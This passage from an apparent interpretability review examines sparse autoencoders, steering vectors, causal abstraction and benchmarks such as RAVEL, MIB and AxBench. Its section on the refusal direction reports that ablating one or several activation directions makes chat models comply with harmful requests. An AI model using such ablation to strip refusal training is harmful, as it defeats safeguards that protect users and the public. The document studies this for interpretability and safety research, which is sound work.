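| Translate a word | 89.9 (98.7) | 72.9 (98.2) | 66.0 (97.5) |

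Selecting latents only by how often they fire evidently found sets that matter. In the TopK SAE, removing just nine latents ruined performance on the trigger-word task. The damage varied greatly with the type of SAE, and the result does not show whether each latent in a set is necessary.

Hoang and colleagues removed latents one at a time, each in up to 64 contexts, and compared the resulting changes in the model's logits. Removing a latent always moves the activation along its decoder direction, but later layers can turn that movement into different changes in the output. Of the 239 latents selected for the four tasks (counting a latent once for each task it served), only three changed the logits in a consistent direction. Another three had effects confined to a few dimensions, 74 had effects that were diffuse or had no simple structure that the method could resolve, and the method could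 not classify the other 159.

Latents for the country of a city had structured effects more often. Among those with enough data, 14% in the ReLU SAE, 36% in the TopK SAE and 30% in the third had effects that occupied a few dimensions or had similar partial structure. A single consistent direction was still rare, occurring in 25 of more than 10,000 latents. All these results come from one layer of one model.

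A latent can have a causal role even if its effect on the logits is inconsistent across prompts. Suppose a high-level model has a variable for the position of the word to copy. Changing that variable should raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so a latent that represents it correctly would raise different logits in different prompts. But random interference could also have inconsistent effects. To tell the two apart, we need a high-level model that predicts how the logits should change in each prompt, and an interchange intervention to test the prediction.

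### Latents as hypotheses

Researchers can accept these limits and still find SAEs useful. If they treat latents as hypotheses to test later, training needs to produce good candidates but doesn't need to prove that the network uses them. Zhang and Wang take a similar position. They list five requirements for a good set of latents, including that each one has a single meaning and that few are active at once, and they call these requirements necessary but not sufficient for causal use. On this view, the usefulness of SAEs depends on whether they produce candidates that a researcher would not have found otherwise, and whether those candidates pass later tests.

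Marks and colleagues put this approach into practice with sparse feature circuits. The method treats latents as parts of a circuit and uses gradient-based scores to estimate how much each one affects a chosen output. It also includes the SAE's reconstruction error in the circuit, so the analysis doesn't hide what the latents fail to capture. Marks and colleagues then ablate everything outside the circuit to test whether the circuit alone can produce the behaviour. In one application, people read the labels of latents in a profession classifier and picked out those about gender. Removing these latents made the classifier rely less on gender, so in this case an intervention supported the labels.

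Tests of this kind need a baseline that accounts for the search, because a researcher choosing among thousands of directions may find some that work by luck. Hoang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, in which SAEs with encoders and decoders frozen at random values performed about as well as fully trained ones at causal editing. A successful edit may therefore result more from the choice of latents than from what the SAE learned. Sparse feature circuits also rely mainly on ablation, so they do not show whether different values of a latent have the effects its label implies.

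## Steering vectors and the evidence from changed behaviour

Steering shows a vector's causal effect directly. A researcher adds the vector to an activation, runs the rest of the network and reads the new output. If a language model becomes more polite, the edit caused the change. Probes and SAEs need a separate experiment to show that the features they find affect the output.

Researchers count steering as a success when the output changes the way they wanted. Causal abstraction also requires a high-level model, which steering lacks, to predict what should happen when a particular variable takes a particular value, including on inputs where the result is unwelcome.

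### How researchers make and apply steering vectors

The most common recipe subtracts averages. Tan and colleagues use it in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), following a protocol called contrastive activation addition. Each item in their datasets is a question with two possible answers, one of which shows the target behaviour. The model reads the question once with each answer, and the researcher records the activation at the answer's token in one layer. The steering vector is the average difference:

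v = mean of [h(question, answer with the behaviour) − h(question, answer without it)]

The answers are letters such as A and B, so Tan and colleagues randomise which letter goes with the behaviour. Otherwise the vector might encode only the letter.

The weights of a linear probe or the decoder direction of an SAE latent can also serve as a steering vector. Researchers can instead train a vector directly by freezing the network and adjusting the vector by gradient descent until the wanted output becomes likely. According to the post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, a vector trained on one example can change refusals, or the model's tendency to invent information, across many inputs.

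To apply the vector, the researcher adds a multiple of it to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Tan and colleagues add the vector at one layer, on the last token, but practice varies. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trains vectors that are applied only to the prompt, and compares them with asking the model for the behaviour. The steering benchmark AxBench also includes this baseline. *SteeringSafety* (2025) allows edits at several layers, or only on prompts that meet some condition. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists newer methods that scale or rotate activations instead of adding to them.

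Adding a difference-of-means vector with α = 1 shifts the average activation for examples without the behaviour exactly to the average for examples with it. But researchers often choose α by its effect on behaviour, so the edited activation may be far from the values the network produces on its own.

### Steering the example network

Suppose we want the network in the running example to output 1. It already does so for three of the four inputs, whose activations are (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 0), with an average of (4/3, 4/3, 0). The remaining input has activation (0, 0, 0). Subtracting this from the average gives the steering vector, (4/3, 4/3, 0).

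The table gives the network's output after adding this vector and several alternatives.

| Vector added | Output at S = 0 | Output at S = 1 | Output at S = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference of means, (4/3, 4/3, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Its negative, (−4/3, −4/3, 0) | −4/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| Weights of a perfect probe, (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector trained on the input (0, 0), (½, 0, ½) | 1 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
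| Unit step in h3, (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The difference of means raises the output to 1 at S = 0, as intended, and leaves the other outputs unchanged. But it does this by setting h1 to 4/3, a value S never takes, so the counting algorithm has no state that corresponds to the steered network.

If the direction carries the concept "at least one input is 1", subtracting the vector should turn the output off. Instead, the network outputs 2/3 at S = 2 and −1/3 at S = 1. The algorithm can't produce either number, so here the mismatch appears in the output.

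The trained vector is optimised only for behaviour. On the input (0, 0), gradient descent starts from the zero vector and raises h1 and h3 equally, because the output has a derivative of 1 with respect to each. It stops when both reach ½ and the output is 1. The resulting vector is shorter than (1, 0, 0), which would give the same output. But half of its effect runs through h3, which is 0 on every real input, and on the other inputs it changes the output to 3/2.

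Adding 1 to h3 alone also gives the wanted output at S = 0. But no interchange intervention on h3 has any effect, because h3 is 0 on every input. Steering can therefore change the output through a unit that plays no part in how the network computes its answers.

### Why control does not imply an explanation

Geiger and colleagues draw this asymmetry in general terms. A successful interchange intervention analysis implies the ability to control the network. Someone who knows that h1 represents S, and that the output depends on S, can change the output by changing h1. Control doesn't imply a successful analysis, because steering can push activations outside the range that inputs produce, and can even act on activations that are the same for every input. (The implication from interchange to control has complications of its own, since *Parasite Features* (2026) proves that under certain assumptions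 an interchange intervention can itself succeed by pushing on a direction that is nearly dormant on real inputs.)

Steering still fits into the framework. Adding a vector replaces one mechanism with another, whereas an ordinary intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. In the example, h1 = a + b becomes h1 = a + b + 4/3. Geiger and colleagues define interventions broadly enough to include this. To accommodate steering, they define the matching ω, which pairs interventions on the network with interventions on the algorithm, for steering interventions instead of interchange interventions.

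The repair works for one of the vectors in the example. In the coarser algorithm, the variable represents only whether at least one input is 1, and an h1 of 1 or more translates to "yes". Adding (4/3, 4/3, 0) then matches setting that variable to "yes", because for every input the network's state translates correctly and the output is 1. Subtracting the vector doesn't match setting the variable to any value, because it gives outputs such as −1/3, which the algorithm cannot produce.

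We can also repair the case of h3, but the result is uninformative. If we pair "add 1 to h3" with "add 1 to the output" and allow the high-level output to be 2, the high-level model predicts the steered network perfectly. It would do so however the network computed its answer, whether by counting its inputs, looking the answer up in a table or some other method, because the edit bypasses that computation.

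Geiger and colleagues concede that an analysis that defines ω only on steering interventions will fail to show how the network reasons, though it may show how to control that reasoning. Control may be what the user needs for some purposes, such as auditing a model before release. Steering can be expressed in causal abstraction but not derived from it, because the definition of causal abstraction gives no reason to add a fixed vector. The results are also a weak test of any high-level model chosen afterwards to fit them.

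*From Weights to Activations* (2026) makes the stronger claim that steering methods meet the criteria for causal interventions, since they "target specific causal variables", change them in controlled ways and have predictable effects downstream. The change is controlled in the sense that the experimenter knows exactly what they added. But a change in behaviour does not establish whether the vector targets a specific variable, which is an empirical question.

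### A difference of means that writes a state

Steering by vector arithmetic can pass a proper test if someone supplies the high-level model. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter language models to track a state through a sequence of moves and write it down after each move. Each of the eight possible states consists of a visible part, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. The rule for updating the state is known exactly, so it can serve as the high-level model.

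At the token where the model has written the current hidden bit, the researchers flipped the bit internally and left the written token unchanged. They took the average activation for the state with the opposite bit, subtracted the average for the current state, kept the part of the difference that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace, and added that part to the activation. Up to this point, this is ordinary steering with a difference of means.

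If the edit changes the state that the model works from, the model should apply the next move to the edited state. Shih and colleagues tested this on cases where the edited and original states lead to different next bits. The model followed the edited state in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another. With edits of the same rank in random subspaces, it did so in about 2% of cases. Mistral-7B, from a second model family, followed the edited state in 93% and 94% of cases.

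An edit that only pushed the model towards a particular answer could also produce these figures, so Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed and changed the upcoming move. The model's next state changed accordingly. They also copied in an activation from a real occurrence of the target state, where the original continuation conflicted with the current move. Under the first set of rules, the model followed the current move in 80% of cases and the original continuation in 20%.

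This experiment meets all four requirements of causal abstraction. Its conditions were favourable, though, because the training taught the models to write out their states and the task had a known update rule, which few real tasks have.

### Activations outside the normal range

Shih and colleagues then steered one of the same models with function vectors, a more usual method. A function vector is the average output of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. Adding one produced the target next state in 64.3% of held-out cases, not far below the 80% from editing the state. The two edits might appear to do the same thing if judged by outputs alone.

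Inside the network, the function vector and the matching state edit were quite different. The function vector was 2.19 times as large and pointed in a largely different direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.254. At most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the subspace that holds the state. Shih and colleagues do not rule out that later layers convert the function vector into a state edit.

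They also tested function vectors on two ordinary tasks: putting verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English words into Spanish in a Llama model. Each prompt gave ten worked examples and a query. In the shuffled version, the examples had the wrong answers, so they no longer showed a consistent task. They tested how far an edit at the last token of the shuffled prompt could restore the right answer.

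The table shows how much each edit changes the model's preference for the right answer. A score of 1 means the edit has the same effect as copying in the activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer.

| Edit at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
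| Function vector, full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Other directions, same full size | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

Copying the activation at one layer, which is an interchange intervention, had almost no effect. Adding the function vector at the same place worked well, but only when the vector was 77 times the size of the typical natural difference between the two prompts' activations in Qwen, and 26 times in Llama. These trained networks show Geiger and colleagues' asymmetry, in which adding a vector can control behaviour at a location where exchanging real values has almost no effect.

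In Llama, the other directions had little effect, so a large push in any direction does not explain the result. In Qwen, three other directions related to the prompts or to another task did slightly better than the function vector. Shih and colleagues also changed which labels counted as correct. The unedited models adapted to the new labels, but the vector's effect did not reverse. The vector evidently works partly by favouring particular words rather than whatever answer the task requires.

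These models may still represent the task even though the exchange failed. The wrong examples remained in the prompt, and later layers could use them again after the edit. Shih and colleagues tested one layer and one task per model, chosen because steering worked well there.

Steering at a natural scale may still push an activation outside its normal range. If the activations for the days of the week lie on a circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts through the interior, where no day's activation lies. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight-line steering with steering along the curved surface on which real activations lie. The second method requires the researcher to estimate that surface first.

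### Many vectors with the same effect

Even when a vector stays in range, its effect on behaviour may not identify it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer a proof. For a small edit, the change in a model's logits is approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. Suppose some other vector v₀ has no effect to this approximation, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then:

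J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

The vectors v and v + v₀ have the same effect, although they point in different directions. Adding any multiple of v₀ to v also leaves the effect unchanged, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v.

In the example network, h2 is such a direction. The steering vectors (4/3, 4/3, 0), (4/3, 0, 0) and (4/3, −10, 0) produce the same outputs on every input at every strength, so nobody could infer from the outputs which of them represents S.

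However, the proof has a gap because it assumes J has the same null directions for every prompt. In the example, the derivatives at S = 0 are (1, 0, 1), so a small step along (1, 0, −1) has no effect. At S = 2 they are (0, 0, 1), and the same step lowers the output. To leave a steering vector's behaviour unchanged everywhere, a direction must have no effect on any input, and such a direction may not exist even if every prompt has a null direction.

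Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from how activations vary. By their count, activations vary appreciably in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and in 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. But later layers may still respond to a direction in which activations don't vary, as they do to h3. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify the link between variation and the null space.

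Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait they computed a difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts, then added a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Classifiers scored the resulting texts for the trait. They measured the change with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. The average d over ten random vectors was 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen.

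This shows that the traits tolerate small errors in the vector. It is weaker evidence of a null space, since a step of length 1 may be small compared with the steering vector. The logits provide a more direct test, because a vector in the null space would barely move them. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector, the logits moved 54% to 84% as far as they had under steering in Llama, and 85% to 105% as far in Qwen.

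They interpret the logits more favourably because replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal length changed the logits more than adding a perpendicular vector did. But in Qwen, the ratio of the smaller change to the larger was between 0.67 and 0.73, which is about what geometry predicts for a network equally sensitive to all directions. Adding a perpendicular vector of length L moves the activation by L, while replacing the steering vector with a random one moves it by about √2 · L, so the expected ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Llama's ratios, from 0.47 to 0.68, do suggest some reduced sensitivity to the perpendicular vector.

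Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared the difference of means with the direction in which activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed away from each other (a cosine similarity of −0.54), but the scores they produced differed by a d of only 0.19. They take this as striking evidence that very different vectors can be equivalent. The scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect on sentiment.

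The logical point still holds, even though the experiments do not show that most directions are inert. Its proponents extend it to any method that judges a representation only by outputs, including interchange interventions. These interventions rule out vectors that work only through unnatural values, but they gave h1 and the direction (1, 1, 0) the same perfect IIA.

### Why steering works on some inputs and not others

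An average effect can hide large differences between inputs. In the example, subtracting the steering vector lowers the output by 1/3 at S = 2 and by 4/3 at S = 1. Adding it changes the output only at S = 0.

The same problem is well documented in language models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, which found that reliability depended heavily on the behaviour and that some behaviours could not be steered. Even when a vector worked on average, it could have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on individual prompts. Vectors also transferred poorly to prompts unlike those used to make them.

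Braun looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the training activations, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each pair of contrasting prompts gives a difference in activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose differences pointed in similar directions, and for those where the activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

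Researchers can use these measures before steering to spot a risk of uneven effects, but good scores don't guarantee a uniform effect. In the example, the differences all point in the same direction and the separation is perfect, yet the effect still varies because it also depends on the later layers.

Braun also made vectors from seven types of prompt. For the same behaviour, the vectors pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Reliability therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour than on which vector is used. The results also support the logical point about non-identifiability, since several directions served the same purpose.

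### Correctness that a probe can read but a vector cannot improve

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues tried to steer a model towards correct reasoning. They trained a transformer with three million parameters on an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out its search step by step and can go back to an earlier state when it reaches a dead end. An exact calculation can show whether the target is still reachable from each state without going back.

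Linear probes could predict from the activations whether the final answer would be correct. Their accuracy rose during the search, reaching about 0.94 by the end (chance is 0.5). The high accuracy at the end is partly to be expected, because by then the model has usually written down whether it reached the target.

Nwadike and colleagues built steering vectors from probe weights, from differences of means, and by training vectors directly to produce a correct final answer. They tried many layers, components, positions and strengths. On 256 test problems, steering attention heads corrected at most five answers in any setting. Difference-of-means vectors corrected five answers but made four correct ones wrong. Trained vectors corrected five and made three wrong, and probe directions applied to all 22 heads corrected three and made seven wrong. Steering at every step changed more answers, mostly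 for the worse.

The vectors did change how long the model searched and how often it backtracked. The results rule out a large, reliable gain, but not one of about a percentage point.

A high-level model helps explain why. Suppose the network has a variable for whether the target is still reachable and uses it to decide whether to go back. Setting that variable to "yes" in a dead end should make the network continue down the dead end. It would not identify the right sum, which differs from puzzle to puzzle and so can't be specified by one fixed vector. Intervening on a real correctness variable could therefore make the answers worse. The lack of improvement shows that the directions are poor tools for raising accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the network uses them in its search. A more direct test would be to swap their values between dead ends and states where the target is reachable,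 then check whether the model goes back when it should.

### The refusal direction

The best evidence that a steering vector can correspond to a causal variable comes from chat models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed a direction by taking the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction from the activations made models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

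Control in both directions is stronger evidence than most steering provides. It also suggests a simple high-level model in which a variable records whether the request is harmful, and the chat model refuses if the value is "yes". Adding the direction should then produce refusal and removing it should produce compliance, and both happen. In the example network, the difference of means passed the addition test but not the removal test.

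However, the same results are also consistent with the direction representing the decision to refuse, which depends on harmfulness but isn't the same thing. To test which it represents, one could ask the chat model whether a request is harmful, while swapping the component along the direction between a harmful and a harmless request. The answer should change if the direction represents harmfulness, and stay the same if it represents the decision to refuse.

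Joshi and colleagues use refusal to show what each kind of evidence can support. An intervention that induces refusal supports the claim that editing activations at that location changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not establish that the edited part is the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. It also does not show what would have made the model refuse in a particular case where a jailbreak succeeded.

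Later work has cast doubt on the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for further directions that also control refusal, and required each one to be independent of those already found. Two directions are independent here if removing one barely changes how strongly the model represents the other. The search found several. Removing them led models to answer harmful requests significantly more often than removing random vectors did, though the effect shrank with each new direction. This decline may mean that a model has only a few such directions, or that the search becomes harder with each added constraint.

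*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal. Their cosine similarities were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Steering with any of them still had much the same effect, in that the model refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Removing directions gave different results, because other components of refusal remained. An analysis with sparse autoencoders found a core of latents common to the categories, along with others that affect the style of a refusal.

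Causal abstraction can accommodate both findings, much as it can latents that split. A description with a single variable for refusal and a finer one with a variable for each category can both be correct. But the alignment map for the single variable would then have to cover all the directions that contribute to it. Steering along any one of these directions can be enough to trigger a refusal, which explains why steering makes them look alike. To set the variable to "no", an experimenter has to intervene on all of them at once.

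### Training steering directions with interchange interventions

Steering vectors lack a test on natural values, and one remedy is to build that test into their training. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* with Concept DAS, a method that adapts distributed alignment search to steering. They argue that methods which train vectors directly for a wanted output tend to overfit and can produce unnatural text, and they hypothesise that good steering requires finding the mechanism the model already uses.

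In the example, exchanging values avoids both problems that the trained vector had, while adding a vector with a freely chosen strength does not guard against either. An exchange along (1, 1, 0) can only set S to 0, 1 or 2, because real inputs supply only those values. An exchange of h3 has no effect, so training would not favour it.

Concept DAS also replaces the usual training target with one that matches output distributions. A companion post, *Concept Distributed Alignment Search for Faithful Representation Steering*, compares the method to self-distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs it gives when its prompt contains an instruction. These outputs are easier to obtain than the high-level predictions that the original DAS needs, and they exist for concepts such as politeness that have no known algorithm. But they show only how the model behaves with the instruction, so a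 direction that reproduces this behaviour could represent the concept, the decision to follow the instruction, or something else that the instruction changes.

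## Benchmarks that run the methods on the same task

Most of the evidence so far comes from studies in which researchers tested one method on a task they chose themselves. A benchmark tests several methods on the same network and task, so their scores can be compared. But some benchmarks score how well a method detects a concept in text, while others score how well it controls the network's output or finds the part of the network that plays a given causal role. The methods also receive different amounts of labelled data.

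Arora, Jurafsky and Potts built an early benchmark, CausalGym, in 2024, using grammatical tasks such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. The experimenter swaps a value inside a language model between two nearly identical sentences, and the score is how far the model's next-word prediction shifts. Probes and distributed alignment search (DAS) both learned from labelled sentences, and DAS shifted the predictions most. The score measures causal effect, but it does not measure whether the swap changed anything else.

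### Changing one attribute and leaving the rest alone

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) added that check. The benchmark covers facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each city has six attributes, including country, continent and language. A method has to find a part of the activation that carries one attribute and none of the others.

Suppose a method picks out part of Llama-2-7B's activations as the part that encodes a city's continent. The base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". If the experimenter replaces that part of the Paris activation with its value from the Tokyo activation, the model should output "Asia". The same replacement in the prompt "People in Paris speak" should leave the output as "French". If the output changes to "Japanese", the part also encodes language.

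RAVEL averages two scores. The cause score is the share of replacements that change the target attribute as intended, and the isolation score is the share that leave other attributes unchanged. The average measures causal role because it reflects both what interchange interventions should change and what they should not.

The table gives scores in percent for cities held out from training, followed by the average over all five entity types. The probe here is adversarial and looks for the subspace whose removal most reduces a linear classifier's ability to predict the attribute.

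| Method | Training signal | Cause, cities | Isolation, cities | Average, cities | Average, all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Attribute labels | 46.2 | 51.6 | 48.9 | 48.8 |
| SAE | Reconstruction, then attribute labels to select latents | 23.7 | 81.9 | 52.8 | 48.6 |
| Selected neurons | Results of interventions | 61.0 | 52.6 | 56.8 | 52.2 |
| DAS | Results of interventions | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 56.5 |
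| Multi-task DAS | Results of interventions, including isolation | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 | 60.1 |

The averages make the methods look more successful than they are, because an edit that did nothing would still average about 48 (slightly more if some pairs share an answer). Its Cause score would be near zero, and its isolation score would be about 95, since Llama answers about 95% of the benchmark's questions correctly without any edit. Over all five types, the probe and the SAE average barely more than this.

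The probe and the SAE reach their results in different ways. Intervening on the probe's subspace changes many answers, both intended and unintended, while exchanging SAE latents mostly leaves the model's answers unchanged. When the target attribute was a city's language, exchanging the latents produced the intended change in only 5.0% of cases and left other attributes intact in 91.8%.

The results for Nobel laureates show especially clearly that accurate decoding does not establish a causal role. For familiar laureates in newly worded prompts, linear classifiers predicted all five attributes with 1.00 accuracy, but exchanging the probe's subspace produced the intended answer in only 39.4% of cases. For unfamiliar laureates, no method transferred the year of birth more than 2.3% of the time.

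A low score may also be due to the network. Huang and colleagues found country and language hard to separate with every supervised method they tried, which suggests that Llama does not store them separately. Nobody knows the highest score a method could achieve.

The SAEs in this comparison were small. They had 16,384 latents and were trained on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity. Chaudhary and Geiger instead tested four published SAEs for GPT-2 small, using RAVEL's questions about the country and continent of a city. They trained a mask to choose which latents to exchange, and the same kind of mask for individual neurons. The SAEs struggled to match the neurons, and none came close to DAS.

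### Finding a variable from a stated algorithm

RAVEL tests where a network stores a fact but does not include an algorithm that uses the fact in later steps. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes such algorithms and scores methods by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

For multiple-choice questions, the benchmark's high-level model first computes the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. To tell these two variables apart, the benchmark uses source prompts in which both the position and the letters differ from those in the base prompt. Swapping in the source's position should make the network answer with the letter at that position in the base prompt, while swapping in the source's letter should make it answer with that letter, wherever it appears.

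For addition, the high-level model computes a carry. The base "17 + 25" has a carry of 1 and the source "30 + 47" has a carry of 0. If the experimenter replaces the base's carry with the source's, the network should answer 32 instead of 42.

The table gives IIA in percent, averaged over layers. The multiple-choice questions are easy science questions from a standard test set. A trained mask selects which neurons, principal components or SAE latents to exchange.

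| What the experimenter exchanges | Letter, Gemma-2-2B | Position, Gemma-2-2B | Letter, Llama-3.1-8B | Position, Llama-3.1-8B | Carry, Gemma-2-2B | Carry, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 88 | 76 | 88 | 74 | 31 | 54 |
| Neurons | 82 | 63 | 85 | 69 | 33 | 47 |
| Principal components | 78 | 64 | 84 | 72 | 32 | 37 |
| SAE latents | 70 | 54 | 74 | 55 | 32 | 38 |

SAE latents did worse than plain neurons on every variable except the carry in Gemma, where all the methods scored nearly the same. DAS did best in the other five columns. But in Gemma's best layer for the carry, DAS reached only 35%, while SAE latents and principal components reached 44%.

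The low scores for the carry could mean that the methods missed the variable or that the models add numbers without carrying. IIA can't be used to tell which, because it would be low in either case.

Later in 2025, other researchers tried to improve on these results in a shared task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team made significant gains in locating variables by using non-linear maps from activations to features. Flexible maps can also fit wrong algorithms, so a higher IIA from such a map isn't necessarily better evidence.

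### Ranking connections, with and without a known circuit

MIB tests gradient attribution in a separate track for methods that rank components and connections. A method scores every connection in a network. The experimenter keeps the top-ranked ones as a circuit and gives the rest the values they take on an altered prompt. The benchmark then measures how much of the network's preference for the right answer remains. It repeats this for circuits of different sizes and reports the average distance from full preservation, so 0 is best.

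Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to implement a known circuit. For this network they report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a connection from the true circuit ranks above one from outside it. Random ranking should give about 0.5. All the results below are for one task, in which the model must finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

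| Ranking method | Distance, GPT-2 small | Distance, Qwen-2.5-0.5B | AUROC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| The same with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| The same with integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
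| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Gradient scores with IG find connections that matter together, and on Qwen they do this far better than exact patching. This may be partly because exact patching measures each connection on its own, while the test removes many at once. Mueller and colleagues also had to run exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow.

The methods rank differently when they are scored against the known circuit. Information flow routes, which score connections by the similarity of vectors and use no interventions, were barely better than random on Qwen but tied with one version of IG at recovering the true circuit. Exact patching did worse than random at recovering it. These results come from only one trained network, so the order may not hold elsewhere. But this is the only column that compares the rankings with a correct answer, and it gives little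 reason to assume that a circuit that preserves behaviour is the one the network uses.

Entrants in the shared task reduced the distances slightly by combining several rankings or discarding connections whose scores changed sign between samples. The best distance on GPT-2 fell from 0.03, the best among gradient methods, to 0.02, which leaves almost no room for improvement on that measure.

### Detecting and steering the same concepts

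*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models and found that those that detect a concept well do not always control it well. The concepts came from published labels for SAE latents, and another language model wrote the example texts. Supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

For detection, each method scores passages for the presence of a concept, and the benchmark reports AUROC. For steering, each method is used to introduce the concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

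| Method | Uses labelled examples | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with its published label | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen from examples | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Vector trained for steering | Yes | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
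| Word counts | Yes | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 0.426 | – |
| Gradient times input | Yes | 0.246 | – |

A method's detection score is a poor predictor of how well it steers the model. Given the same examples, a linear probe detects concepts about as well as a difference of means but scores less than half as high on steering. Choosing a better SAE latent for detection raised AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

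It is also weak evidence about the network's internals, because a classifier that only counts the words in a passage scored 0.914 without using any activations.

The gradient results test an unusual application. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on the language model's activations, then used gradients to score each token's influence on the classifier rather than on the language model's output. The AUROC was 0.246, so reversing the scores would give 0.754, which suggests a problem with how the scores are combined or what their sign means. The low AUROC therefore does not show that gradients contain no information about the concepts.

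Detection remains useful for monitoring a model. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs for this purpose by comparing probes trained on SAE latents with probes trained on the original activations, with the same labels for both. They used 113 datasets and made some tasks harder with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or a change in the type of text. The SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes gave no consistent improvement. These results do not show what the language model does with the information.

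In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut AxBench's verdict on steering. They suspected that the published labels were at fault, a possibility Wu and colleagues had also acknowledged. They matched latents to tags by comparing how often each latent fired in Stack Exchange posts with the tags users had given those posts, rather than asking a language model to describe each latent. They then filtered for latents with a strong effect on the output and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

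With these pairs, SAE steering in Gemma-2-9B came close to the published AxBench scores for LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, but still fell short of prompting. Dropping the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference, so latents chosen by correlation alone often controlled the concept in their label.

Jørgensen and Hansen show that an SAE contains some latents that steer well, but they didn't rerun the AxBench comparison. They used different concepts and kept only the best matches. Prompting also scored higher on their concepts than on AxBench's, probably because the labels were simpler, and LoRA might have scored higher too. Someone who wants to steer a particular concept still needs the SAE to have a good latent for it.

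### Testing the tests on known systems

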